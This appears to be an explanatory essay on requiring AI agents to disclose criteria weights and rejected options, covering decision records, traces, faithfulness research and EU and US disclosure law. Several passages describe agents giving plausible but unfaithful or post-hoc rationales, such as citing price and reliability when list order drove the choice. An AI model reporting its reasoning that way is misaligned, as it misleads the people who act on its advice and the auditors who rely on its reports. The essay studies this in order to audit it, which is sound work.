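# Requiring AI agents to disclose rejected alternatives and the weights behind their recommendations

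## What a decision record contains and where its parts come from

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, using tools such as search, databases or payment systems. When someone asks an agent to recommend a supplier, a loan decision or a medical treatment, it usually returns a choice and a few supporting sentences. The person who has to act on that choice may also want to know which other options the agent had, which criteria it applied, and how much each criterion counted. A decision record is the stored account of one such decision, with its inputs, options, criteria, weights, choice and reasons. A document with these parts is easy to produce, but making it accurate is much harder, and how hard depends on where each entry comes from.

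In an invented example, a company asks an agent to choose between three suppliers. The agent recommends supplier A and includes a table of ratings out of 10, where a higher rating for price means a cheaper offer.

| Supplier | Price (weight 0.5) | Reliability (weight 0.3) | Warranty (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7.3 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7.2 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 9 | 6.5 |

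B and C are the rejected alternatives because they were in the candidate set (the options available to the agent at that step) and the agent did not choose them. B lost by a tenth of a point. If the price weight were 0.52 instead of 0.50, with the other two weights reduced in proportion, B would win by 7.27 to 7.25. So the buyer has good reason to care whether 0.50 is the real figure or just a round number the model wrote down.

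### How an agent gets to A

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Each fragment is the result of a long calculation over all the text before it. Ordinary software turns the model into an agent. The software gives the model the buyer's request, the operator's instructions and a list of tools. When the model writes a line that the software recognises as a search query, the software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. The model may open the three offers and write working notes on each. Text that a model writes while working on a problem, before its answer, is called its chain of thought. Eventually the model recommends A and gives reasons.

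Nothing in that loop has to multiply 6 by 0.5. The model might do the sum in writing, or pass it to a calculator tool, and then a table of weights does exist before the choice. It might equally produce "A" from its reading of the offers and come up with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 only because the answer format calls for weights. Even a table that comes first settles less than one would hope, since a model that already leans towards A can rate its reliability at 9 where it would otherwise have put 8. (At 8, B wins.)

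A model contains billions of numbers set by training. Engineers also call these weights, but they are not the weights in the table, and nothing guarantees that any of them represents the importance of price. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, attributes the mismatch to how these models compute. Many components process overlapping information in parallel, whereas a written account runs in sequence, so it can follow at most one of several routes to the answer. For 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the fact, recognise the eight times table and compute the division all at once, then write out a long division. The evidence comes largely from smaller models, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, and may not carry over perfectly to larger ones. It shows that an agent need not contain a table of weights, though it doesn't rule out that some agents contain something like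 one.

### What a weight means

The table uses the additive rule: an option's score is the sum, over all criteria, of weight times rating.

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Here each v is the option's rating on one criterion, each w is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. A criterion is a measure on which the options can differ and on which the buyer prefers more or less. The theory behind such sums is about half a century old. Raiffa and Keeney circulated *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975), the manuscript of what became a textbook on the subject. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) cites that textbook for the condition the rule requires. With three or more criteria, an additive score can represent someone's preferences if and only if the criteria are "mutually preferentially independent",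 meaning that the trade-offs among any of them do not depend on the levels of the rest.

That condition is easy to violate. Suppose the buyer would pay much more for a long warranty from an unreliable supplier, but almost nothing extra for the same warranty from a reliable one. Then the exchange rate between price and warranty changes with reliability, and no fixed set of three weights describes what the buyer wants. According to the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a practical warning sign is that people hesitate to state a preference because "it depends" on another criterion. An agent whose choices depend on its inputs in this way has no single set of weights to disclose, so three fixed numbers in its record would be wrong.

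A second problem is that weights disclose very little without the rating scales. In the supplier table, price ratings run from 4 to 9 and warranty ratings only from 6 to 9. If the agent re-rated the suppliers so that the worst of the three on each criterion got 0 and the best got 10, but kept the same weights, A would score 6.3 and B and C would tie at 5.0. B would drop from near-winner to joint last. To preserve the original comparison, the weights would have to change to roughly 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. This is why the Government Analysis Function rejects weights that people assign from the names of the criteria alone. People give safety a high weight because it sounds important, for example, even where the options barely differ on it. The guide instead recommends "swing weighting", in which people judge how much the move from worst to best on each criterion is worth to them. It also recommends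 analysing cost separately rather than including it in the sum, though the supplier example includes price for simplicity.

A reader also can't infer the weights from a single recommendation. With equal weights, A still wins at 7.7, but C comes second at 7.3 and B last at 6.7. Both sets of weights lead to A, but they imply quite different explanations of why B lost.

### Three sources for one record

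Published designs for decision records mostly specify which fields to fill in. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical agents, lists identifiers, the context given to the agent, the evidence with its sources, the rules applied with their versions, the agent's proposal, a critique of that proposal and the resulting action. The Decision Event Schema in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) has six groups of fields: context, logic, system boundary, quality indicators, human override and time data. Both lists are sensible, but a field labeled "decision logic" can hold either a line from a program's log or a paragraph the model wrote afterwards, and the two deserve very different amounts of trust.

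*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts entries by origin. "Instrumented" entries come from the software that runs the agent, "declared" entries from the agent's own reports, and "inferred" entries from later analysis. A decision record draws on much the same three sources: software logs, the model's written account, and measurements of the model's behaviour.

The logged part is the trace, a time-ordered log of model calls, tool calls and results. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also includes messages between agents, where there are several. For the supplier case, a trace can establish that the search returned the offers in the order A, B, C, that the model opened B's warranty terms, and that it produced its recommendation after reading all three offers. It cannot establish that the warranty terms affected the recommendation. Similarly, a chain of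 thought in the trace proves that the model wrote those words at that moment, but not that they drove the choice. Wang and colleagues stress this point. They also found no reported protection against later editing of traces in the logging systems they surveyed, so an auditor can trust a trace only as much as whoever holds it.

An accurate log can also leave out information an auditor needs. *Brain API* (2026) compares two kinds of record by which of six questions an auditor can settle from each without re-running the system. One is the log of an ordinary admission checker, which receives a single proposed action and passes or blocks it. The other is a fuller record that keeps the ranked candidates. An auditor could settle two questions on average from the checker's log and all six from the fuller record. The checker's log could not show what else was considered because the checker never received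 the alternatives.

The second source is the rationale, the reasons a model gives in words for its choice. It is easy to produce and read, and it is usually the only place where criteria and weights appear. Weights taken from it are called stated weights. The rationale is also the weakest evidence of the three. A model can cite a page it did not use or leave out one that influenced it, and some rationales are post-hoc, meaning that the model writes them after the choice is settled and they play no part in it. An auditor can still use a rationale as a list of specific claims to check, such as "price counted for half."

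Checking it requires the third source, measurement. Resampling means running the same decision many times to see how often each option wins. An intervention changes one input or reasoning step to see whether the choice changes. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) uses both methods. Its audit started with 310 candidate requests, written under paraphrased versions of nine public policies, such as those of Airbnb and eBay. It looked for close calls, which are requests that the model approves in 25% to 75% of repeated decisions. It then showed the model past cases alongside a request and varied whether those cases carried approvals, denials or no decision, while keeping the facts the same. Any shift in the approval rate between those versions is the effect of the recorded outcomes, which a one-sentence reason from the model could not have isolated.

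The mere existence of such close calls matters for the supplier case. If the agent picks A in 60 runs out of 100 and B in the other 40, a record of one run that presents A as the plain result of the arithmetic is misleading, though every logged event in it is correct. With enough varied runs, an analyst can also estimate how much each criterion moves the choice, which gives a revealed weight to set beside the stated one. Measurement has its own blind spots, though. It describes what the model tends to do, under test conditions, and only by inference what happened in the run that the buyer relied on. It also finds only the influences that somebody thought to vary. (The "inferred" category in Wang and colleagues is broader than this and includes the verdicts of human or model judges who read the trace afterwards. Such verdicts are opinions about causes, and a re-run is better evidence.)

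### Faithful and plausible accounts

The standard vocabulary for judging a rationale comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). A rationale is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A rationale can have either property without the other.

Suppose the supplier agent writes that A's reliability and warranty outweigh B's lower price. The sums are correct and the buyer is satisfied. An auditor then lists B first, changing nothing else, and the agent picks B nearly every time. The agent's rationale was plausible but unfaithful, because its choice depended on the order of the list rather than on the table. "I chose A because it came first" would have been a faithful explanation, but buyers would have considered it a poor reason.

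Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to the model's reasoning is possibly the worst case when someone relies on it as a true report. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since people who could see how the model worked would not need the explanation. Nor can faithfulness be measured by whether readers make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights show nothing about how the model reached its answer. By the same logic, a procurement team can like its agent's rationales and find them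 useful for buying well without learning whether they report the agent's actual reasoning.

Researchers disagree somewhat over what "faithful" should cover. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it is also procedurally sound, so an accurate report of bad reasoning would fail their test. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations of a model's mistakes to meet the same standard as explanations of its successes. Their definition is more useful for disclosure, because an auditor looking for list-order effects wants an accurate report of bad reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find a case where it departs from the model, and they call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". In practice, an account needs to be faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs,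 and researchers have built experiments to test that.

People misreport the causes of their choices too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves using general theories about what would be a plausible cause, and are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. They acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong.

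Later work suggests that people can often report their weights fairly well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then state how much weight they had given each attribute. In three studies, the average correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights fitted to that person's choices was 0.80, 0.86 and 0.57. Observers who had seen all the same choices were less accurate, which suggests that the choosers were doing more than guessing from their own behaviour. These results are compatible with the stockings study because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that they had deliberately varied and shown to everyone, whereas the stockings differed only in position, which nobody would give as a reason for buying them. A disclosure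 form with boxes only for price, reliability and warranty would likewise fail to record the influence of list order. Researchers have measured the gap between stated and actual weights in language models separately.

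## What the law requires operators to explain

A private company that asks an agent to pick a supplier generally owes the losing suppliers no explanation. If the same agent refuses someone a loan, screens out a job applicant or raises a tenant's deposit, several laws may apply. Most of them require the operator to disclose the factors behind the decision. Fewer require it to disclose how much each factor counted, and very few require it to disclose the options the agent rejected. Most of these laws don't mention agents, but they apply because of the kind of decision the agent makes or influences.

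### The European right to an explanation

The broadest duty comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use their personal data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The duty covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. An agent that advises a loan officer who actually weighs the case may fall outside it. But in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so an operator can't rely on avoiding the duty by having an employee approve whatever the agent recommends.

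Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 15(1)(h) gives people an explanation of their own case or only a general description of the system. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The case began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency later gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that finding, noticed that the information CK had received showed very good credit standing. The actual profiling had nevertheless led to a refusal, so the stated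 weights were apparently not the ones behind the decision.

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It added that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the actual result differed from the equal-weighting one, and that a controller must explain even a complicated process. The case concerned a scoring firm, and the Court did not discuss language models. Still, "actually applied" reads much more like a requirement for faithful explanations than for plausible ones. A lender that forwards an agent's plausible but unfaithful rationale has not explained the procedure actually applied.

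The Court also held that a controller can't comply by just sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. By that reasoning, giving an applicant an agent's full trace would not be enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual, which tells the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, could be sufficient.

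Counterfactuals can disclose more than they seem to. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the additive rule, using weights of 0.5 for income, 0.3 for repayment history and 0.2 for time in the current job, and approves anyone who reaches 7.0. An applicant with ratings of 6, 8 and 7.5 scores 6.9. To close a gap of 0.1 by changing one rating alone, the applicant needs a rise of 0.1 divided by that criterion's weight:

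- income: 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.20
- repayment history: 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33
- time in job: 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.50

These three numbers are inversely proportional to the weights, and since the weights add up to 1, the applicant can calculate each one. So a lender that gives a counterfactual for every criterion has disclosed (b) without stating the weights. This works only if the score is a weighted sum and the applicant knows the rating scales. If an agent reads the application as text, the lender would have to find the counterfactuals through interventions and resampling.

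The judgment doesn't require a counterfactual for every criterion, and it leaves some doubt about how far (b) extends. It says the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds "and how they have been used", but the release is unofficial and not binding. The safest reading is that the GDPR requires a full explanation of the factors, but an explanation of their importance only as far as the person needs it to understand the result.

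CK's case also raised the question of who checks the explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the personal data it used, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation against other cases. The Austrian court feared that without such a check the right to an explanation would be useless, because a controller could supply false information. The Court of Justice did not make the expert's proposals a minimum requirement, and it did not give CK a right to verify the explanation personally. In practice, verification falls mainly to courts and to data protection authorities, which can demand whatever information they need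 for their work.

### The AI Act and its delayed dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which it defines largely by use. Annex III lists the uses, including creditworthiness checks, recruitment and decisions about public benefits. Article 12 requires the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) to build the system so that it logs events automatically. Under Article 13, the provider must also give deployers, the organisations that use the system, enough information to interpret its output. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months and to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. None of these articles specifies that the logs must record criteria, weights or rejected options. Article 12 covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, and technical standards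 have to define which events those are for an agent.

Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives the affected person an explanation. Someone who believes a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that a person made based on the system's output. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The "main elements" must include at least some of the factors, but the article does not mention their relative importance.

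All four articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 13 and 26. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the wording of the delay does not cover it, and it has applied since August 2026.

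However, the right may be hard to use before December 2027. Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, has been postponed, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 doesn't yet apply to any system. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that this list is already public. The claimant's reading fits the wording better, because the legislators could have postponed Article 86 and did not. But the argument from Article 6 is a serious one, and Article 111 separately exempts many older systems unless their design changes significantly. A deployer that accepts the duty now also can't yet rely on Article 13 to get the necessary information from its provider.

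### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act have since 1977 required a creditor that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the statement must contain the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant didn't meet the creditor's internal standards or that their score was too low. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

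The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. The creditor compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. The choice of comparison can change the reasons given, as the example of the invented lender shows. Here each entry is the rating multiplied by its weight.

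| | Income | Repayment history | Time in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 3.00 | 2.40 | 1.50 | 6.90 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 3.50 | 2.10 | 1.40 | 7.00 |
| Average of all applicants | 3.25 | 2.70 | 1.60 | 7.55 |

The applicant falls short only on income when compared with applicants who barely passed, but falls furthest short on repayment history when compared with all applicants (by 0.30, against 0.25 for income). A notice giving either reason would be lawful, and the lender doesn't have to disclose which comparison it made. So even when the weights are fixed and known, the "principal reason" depends on which comparison the lender chooses. An agent that never assigns points produces no scores to compare, so the lender would need another way to establish which factors mattered.

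A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, goes somewhat further on (b). Since 2011, it has required a lender that relies on a credit score when refusing an applicant to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. The act defines those factors as listed in order of their effect on the score. The applicant therefore learns how the factors rank but not how much each one mattered, and the ranking doesn't cover anything the lender's agent considered besides the credit score.

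### California and Colorado from January 2027

New rules in both states take effect on 1 January 2027 and extend well beyond credit. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them. California's rules apply to businesses above certain size thresholds that use automated technology for significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or health care. Before using it, the business must tell people which categories of personal information affect the output, and whether the decision rests on the output alone or on other factors too. People can later ask how the system processed their information, including its parameters, and what output it produced about them. Those parameters could well include weights, but California's rules don't explicitly require businesses to state how much each factor counted.

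California's rules apply only when the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a recruiter understands the agent's ranking, reviews it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to depart from it. That review would not by itself exempt an employer from Colorado's law, which covers technology that makes, guides or assists a decision, provided that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

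In 2024 Colorado passed an AI act that would have required deployers to disclose the "principal reason or reasons" for an adverse decision. Before it took effect, legislators replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The new act drops the principal-reasons wording, and the law firm Davis Polk counts detailed consumer disclosures among the controversial elements that the act omits. Deployers must send the person a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* summary. Developers and deployers must also keep records for at least three years to demonstrate compliance.

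The Attorney General's draft rules of August 2026 would restore the requirement to give principal reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would require a notice to describe those reasons "with specificity". As under Regulation B, a reference to internal standards would not be enough, but "credit score and length of employment" would be. If a principal reason is an inference about the person, the notice would have to identify the inference and the data behind it, and if it is a score, the notice would have to include the score. The deployer would also have to disclose any fact that triggered an automatic denial. A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be in breach. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, concludes that a hiring tool would be unusable in Colorado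 if its vendor could not produce the principal reasons behind individual outputs.

The draft says little about the relative importance of factors. In one of its examples, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score counted equally with the scores from human interviewers. This explains how much the system's score counted, but not how the system weighed experience against qualifications. The draft adds that developers' instructions should, where appropriate, explain how to determine the "primary factors" behind an output.

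The Attorney General may have exceeded the statute here. SB 26-189 directs the office to adopt rules that clarify the disclosure requirements, and a deployer could argue that restoring a duty the legislature removed goes beyond clarification. But it is hard to usefully describe a system's role in a refusal without giving reasons for the refusal.

The text also kept changing. On the *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the Colorado Attorney General promised a revised draft by 23 September, but the interim draft is dated 6 October. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter on hiring, reports that the Attorney General adopted final rules on 19 November. The adopted Rule 6.2, as Staney quotes it, presumes that a rank, score or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before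 or while deciding. The deployer can rebut this, but needs evidence of what else the human decision-maker considered. Between August and October, the duty to name data sources moved from Rule 6.6 to Rule 7.6, so anyone building a notice should take the wording and numbering of the reasons requirement from the adopted text, not the August draft.

According to Fisher Phillips, Colorado's law excludes tools that only summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. An agent that summarises 87 applications would probably qualify for the exclusion, but one that also picks the best 10 would not.

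### Rules about rankings

EU law on online platforms is more explicit about relative importance, though only in general terms. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms that recommend content or products to set out in their terms and conditions the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It has applied to most platforms since February 2024 and exempts small ones. Since July 2020, Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation has imposed a similar duty on marketplaces toward the businesses that sell through them. It also requires search engines to publish a description of the main parameters they use for ranking and the relative importance of those parameters. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation because it overlaps with newer laws. Article 5 continues to apply until the Parliament and the Council adopt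 a repeal.

Both rules could cover a shopping agent that a marketplace builds into its site, but they would not cover a company's internal procurement agent. The rules require one description for everyone, so "Price matters most because customers care about it most" might satisfy them without telling a seller why it ranked ninth in a particular search. If the marketplace replaces a ranking formula with an agent, it may no longer know whether the published description is true of any given search.

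### Rules that reach the alternatives

Since June 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in the best interest of their retail customers when recommending investments. The Commission interprets this to include considering "reasonably available alternatives" to the recommended product, though a broker does not have to examine every product on the market or find the single best one. The broker also does not have to tell the customer which alternatives it considered, or document its reasons for every recommendation. It must, however, disclose material limits on what it may recommend, such as selling only its own firm's funds.

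Two older bodies of law that don't concern AI go further. Public authorities in the EU that buy above certain values must follow the 2014 procurement directive, which member states had to implement by April 2016. The authority must publish its award criteria and their relative weights before bids arrive, or list the criteria in order of importance if weighting is impossible. On request, it must tell a losing bidder why it lost and what advantages the winning bid had. It must also write a report on the procedure explaining its selections and rejections. If the buyer in the three-supplier example were a city council with a large enough contract, the table of weights would be close to what the law already requires, and supplier B could ask what made A better.

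Medical consent is the other case. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. The court narrowed the duty to disclose alternatives in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), holding that doctors need not mention an option they judge unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. The duty belongs to the doctor, so if an agent recommends only one drug, the doctor must still identify any reasonable alternatives and tell the patient about them.

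### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued in the Austrian courts that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business secret, but the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exception. A controller that claims secrecy must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person gets to see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that CK's expert wanted.

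This is a sensible compromise because the company doesn't get to judge its own claim, but it depends on the company having something to hand over. A lender that rents a language model from another firm can supply its instructions, traces and outputs, but it has no access to the model's internal calculations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* suggests that even those calculations might not contain a tidy set of criteria.

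Colorado's August draft is more lenient. A deployer may withhold a trade secret if it tells the consumer it has done so. A developer must cite its legal authority for withholding information, and must still find a way to meet its disclosure duties without revealing the secret. No neutral party reviews the withheld material under either provision.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to a rule that would give people access to their own scores and rankings. Crenshaw argues that scores often come from proprietary credit or fraud models whose logic someone could reverse-engineer from the scores, so people should receive only the categories of data behind them. The concern is real for simple formulas, since three exact counterfactuals revealed every weight in the lender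 example. It is serious for fraud detection, because a fraudster who knows the weights knows what to fake. But a single score reveals far less than a full set of counterfactuals, and a model that doesn't use a weighted sum is harder to reconstruct from a few answers. Limiting disclosure to categories would remove most of the explanation to prevent a risk that comes mainly from precise and repeated disclosures.

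### Contesting, correcting and supervising

The main argument for these duties is that people can't contest a decision they don't understand. The Court of Justice relied on this argument in CK's case, reasoning that the GDPR right to challenge an automated decision loses much of its value if people don't know the reasons for the decision. *Making review rights usable* (2026), Contestability's summary of Kerry Thornhill's comment on Colorado's October draft, gives an example. An applicant told only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the applicant learns that the employer's records showed four months of relevant experience against a requirement of 12, they can dispute the record, the way the employer applied the requirement, or the inference it drew. Crenshaw's preferred rule would tell applicants only the category of information considered.

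Thornhill also separates the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. For example, an agent might rank a candidate low because of a gap in employment, and a manager might then reject the candidate because the team only had time to interview 10 people. A notice that listed only the agent's factors would explain the ranking accurately but mislead the candidate about why they were rejected.

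Correcting an error requires less information. If a lender has recorded the wrong income, the applicant mainly needs to see the recorded figure. Knowing the factors helps the applicant decide which figures to check, and knowing how much each one mattered helps them decide which errors are worth pursuing. Colorado's correction right covers factual data but excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so someone who thinks an agent misjudged accurate facts has to ask for human review instead.

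Regulators need explanations so they can look for patterns across thousands of decisions that no individual applicant would notice, and they can compel operators to produce records. In joint comments on Colorado's draft rules, the privacy advocacy group EPIC and two other organisations welcomed the rules as a step forward but warned that several provisions would let deployers evade responsibility. The presumption in the adopted Rule 6.2 partly addresses that concern, because it stops an employer from avoiding the notice merely by saying that a person made the final decision.

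### Burden and unverifiable reasons

Opponents of the Colorado rules mostly object to the cost. The law firm Seyfarth warned that the August draft might demand significantly more compliance infrastructure than the statutes suggest. Crenshaw complains that the state published no quantitative cost estimate and that the final rules would arrive shortly before they took effect. Many of Crenshaw's examples concern data sources. The October draft would require deployers to name every source, including those used by their vendors, and in some cases to give a consumer, within 15 days, a list of third parties that hold relevant data. These requirements may well be heavy burdens, but a state could relax them without weakening the duty to explain, because they have little to do with reasons or weights.

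Crenshaw has a better argument about causation. The October draft presumed that an output influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. That presumption covers even a careful recruiter who would have rejected the same candidate without the agent's ranking. Agreement between an output and an outcome is indeed weak evidence of influence, but only the employer can produce better evidence, for example by having recruiters record their judgement before they see the ranking.

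The most serious problem is that an operator may give reasons that nobody can verify. An agent's plausible rationale will look like a compliant notice even if it doesn't reflect how the agent reached its recommendation. Courts and rulemakers have tried to address this by requiring accuracy. The EU court requires operators to explain the principles "actually applied", Regulation B requires the factors "actually considered", and Colorado's August draft makes an inability to explain accurately a breach in itself. But an accuracy requirement has little effect unless someone tests the explanations. The false or incomplete explanation given to CK came to light because it obviously contradicted the outcome. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent a low score with an equally wrong set of weights, the Austrian court might not have noticed.

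The law should treat a notice as a claim that the operator must be able to support with evidence. The wording in the EU, in Regulation B and in Colorado's draft already allows this. Suspending the duty to give reasons until operators can prove them would exempt the systems that are hardest to understand and reward operators for choosing those systems. Whether people benefit from reading such notices is a separate, empirical question.

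### The duties compared

| Rule | Who owes it to whom | In force from | (a) Factors | (b) Relative importance | (c) Rejected alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person affected | May 2018 | Yes | Partly, for instance through counterfactuals | No |
| AI Act, Arts. 12 and 26 | Provider builds in logging; deployer keeps logs and notifies people | Dec 2027 (Annex III uses) | Not expressly | No | No |
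| AI Act, Art. 13 | Provider to deployer | Dec 2027 (Annex III uses) | In general terms | Not expressly | No |
| AI Act, Art. 86 | Deployer to the person affected | Aug 2026, though deployers may dispute this | Main elements of the decision | Not expressly | No |
| Digital Services Act, Art. 27 | Platform to users | Feb 2024 | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Art. 5 | Marketplace to sellers; search engine to the public | July 2020; repeal proposed | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | No |
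| Regulation B | Creditor to applicant | 1977 | Principal reasons | No | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Lender using a credit score to applicant | 2011 | Key factors in the score | Order only | No |
| Regulation Best Interest | Broker to retail customer | June 2020 | No itemised reasons | No | Broker must consider them but need not disclose them |
| California's automated decision rules | Business to consumer | Jan 2027 | Yes | Partly, through parameters | No |
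| Colorado SB 26-189 and August draft rules | Deployer to consumer | Jan 2027 | Principal reasons (in the draft) | Only the system's role in the decision | No |
| EU procurement directive | Public buyer to bidders and authorities | April 2016 | Yes | Yes, published in advance | Yes |
| UK medical consent | Doctor to patient | 2015 | Material risks | No | Yes, if reasonable |

Only two of the 13 rows describe a requirement to disclose rejected alternatives, and neither law was written for automated decisions. Such requirements are rare because most of these laws deal with a yes-or-no decision about one person, such as a loan application, where the only alternative to refusing is granting. In hiring and other choices between people, the rejected alternatives are the other applicants or candidates, who have privacy rights of their own. These difficulties are smaller when an agent chooses between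 suppliers, products or treatments, but outside public procurement and medicine, a buyer who wants to see the rejected options will usually have to ask for them in the contract.

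## Recording what the agent did

A contract can secure only records that some software could make. Even a simple recommendation passes through several systems, often run by different companies, and no single system has access to the whole process.

### One recommendation, step by step

In the three-supplier example, the buyer types a request into the company's purchasing application. The agent software (the ordinary program that calls the model in a loop) assembles the context, the full text that the model will receive, and sends it to the model provider's servers. The context includes the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the buyer's request and perhaps a few past orders. The first model call leads to a search of the supplier database, which returns the three offers. The second leads to a request for supplier B's warranty terms. The third produces the final message,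 which recommends A, and the purchasing application shows it to the buyer.

| Item | Who can log it in full |
|---|---|
| Buyer's request | Purchasing application, agent software |
| Assembled context | Agent software, model provider |
| Chain of thought | Model provider, and the customer only if the provider returns it |
| Tool calls and results | Agent software, whoever runs the tool |
| Suppliers that the database left out of its results | Supplier database |
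| Final message | Model provider, agent software, purchasing application |

The agent software is the best place to record the trace, since almost everything passes through it. The assembled context deserves the most care because it is everything the model was given. If the operator's instructions favoured existing suppliers, for example, they would appear in the context but not in the buyer's request.

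The agent software can record only what it receives from its tools. If 11 suppliers matched the search but the database returned only three, the trace will show three, and an auditor would need the database's own log to find the other eight. When a tool runs on the provider's servers, as built-in web search often does, the agent software may receive only part of what the tool found.

### What the standard fields cover

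Many agents can already produce a trace in a common format. OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what programs do, and its conventions for generative AI specify each field's name. A trace consists of spans, each describing one timed operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates this with VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant. The agent's whole run is one "invoke_agent" span, with a "chat" span under it for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call. The supplier recommendation would therefore produce six spans.

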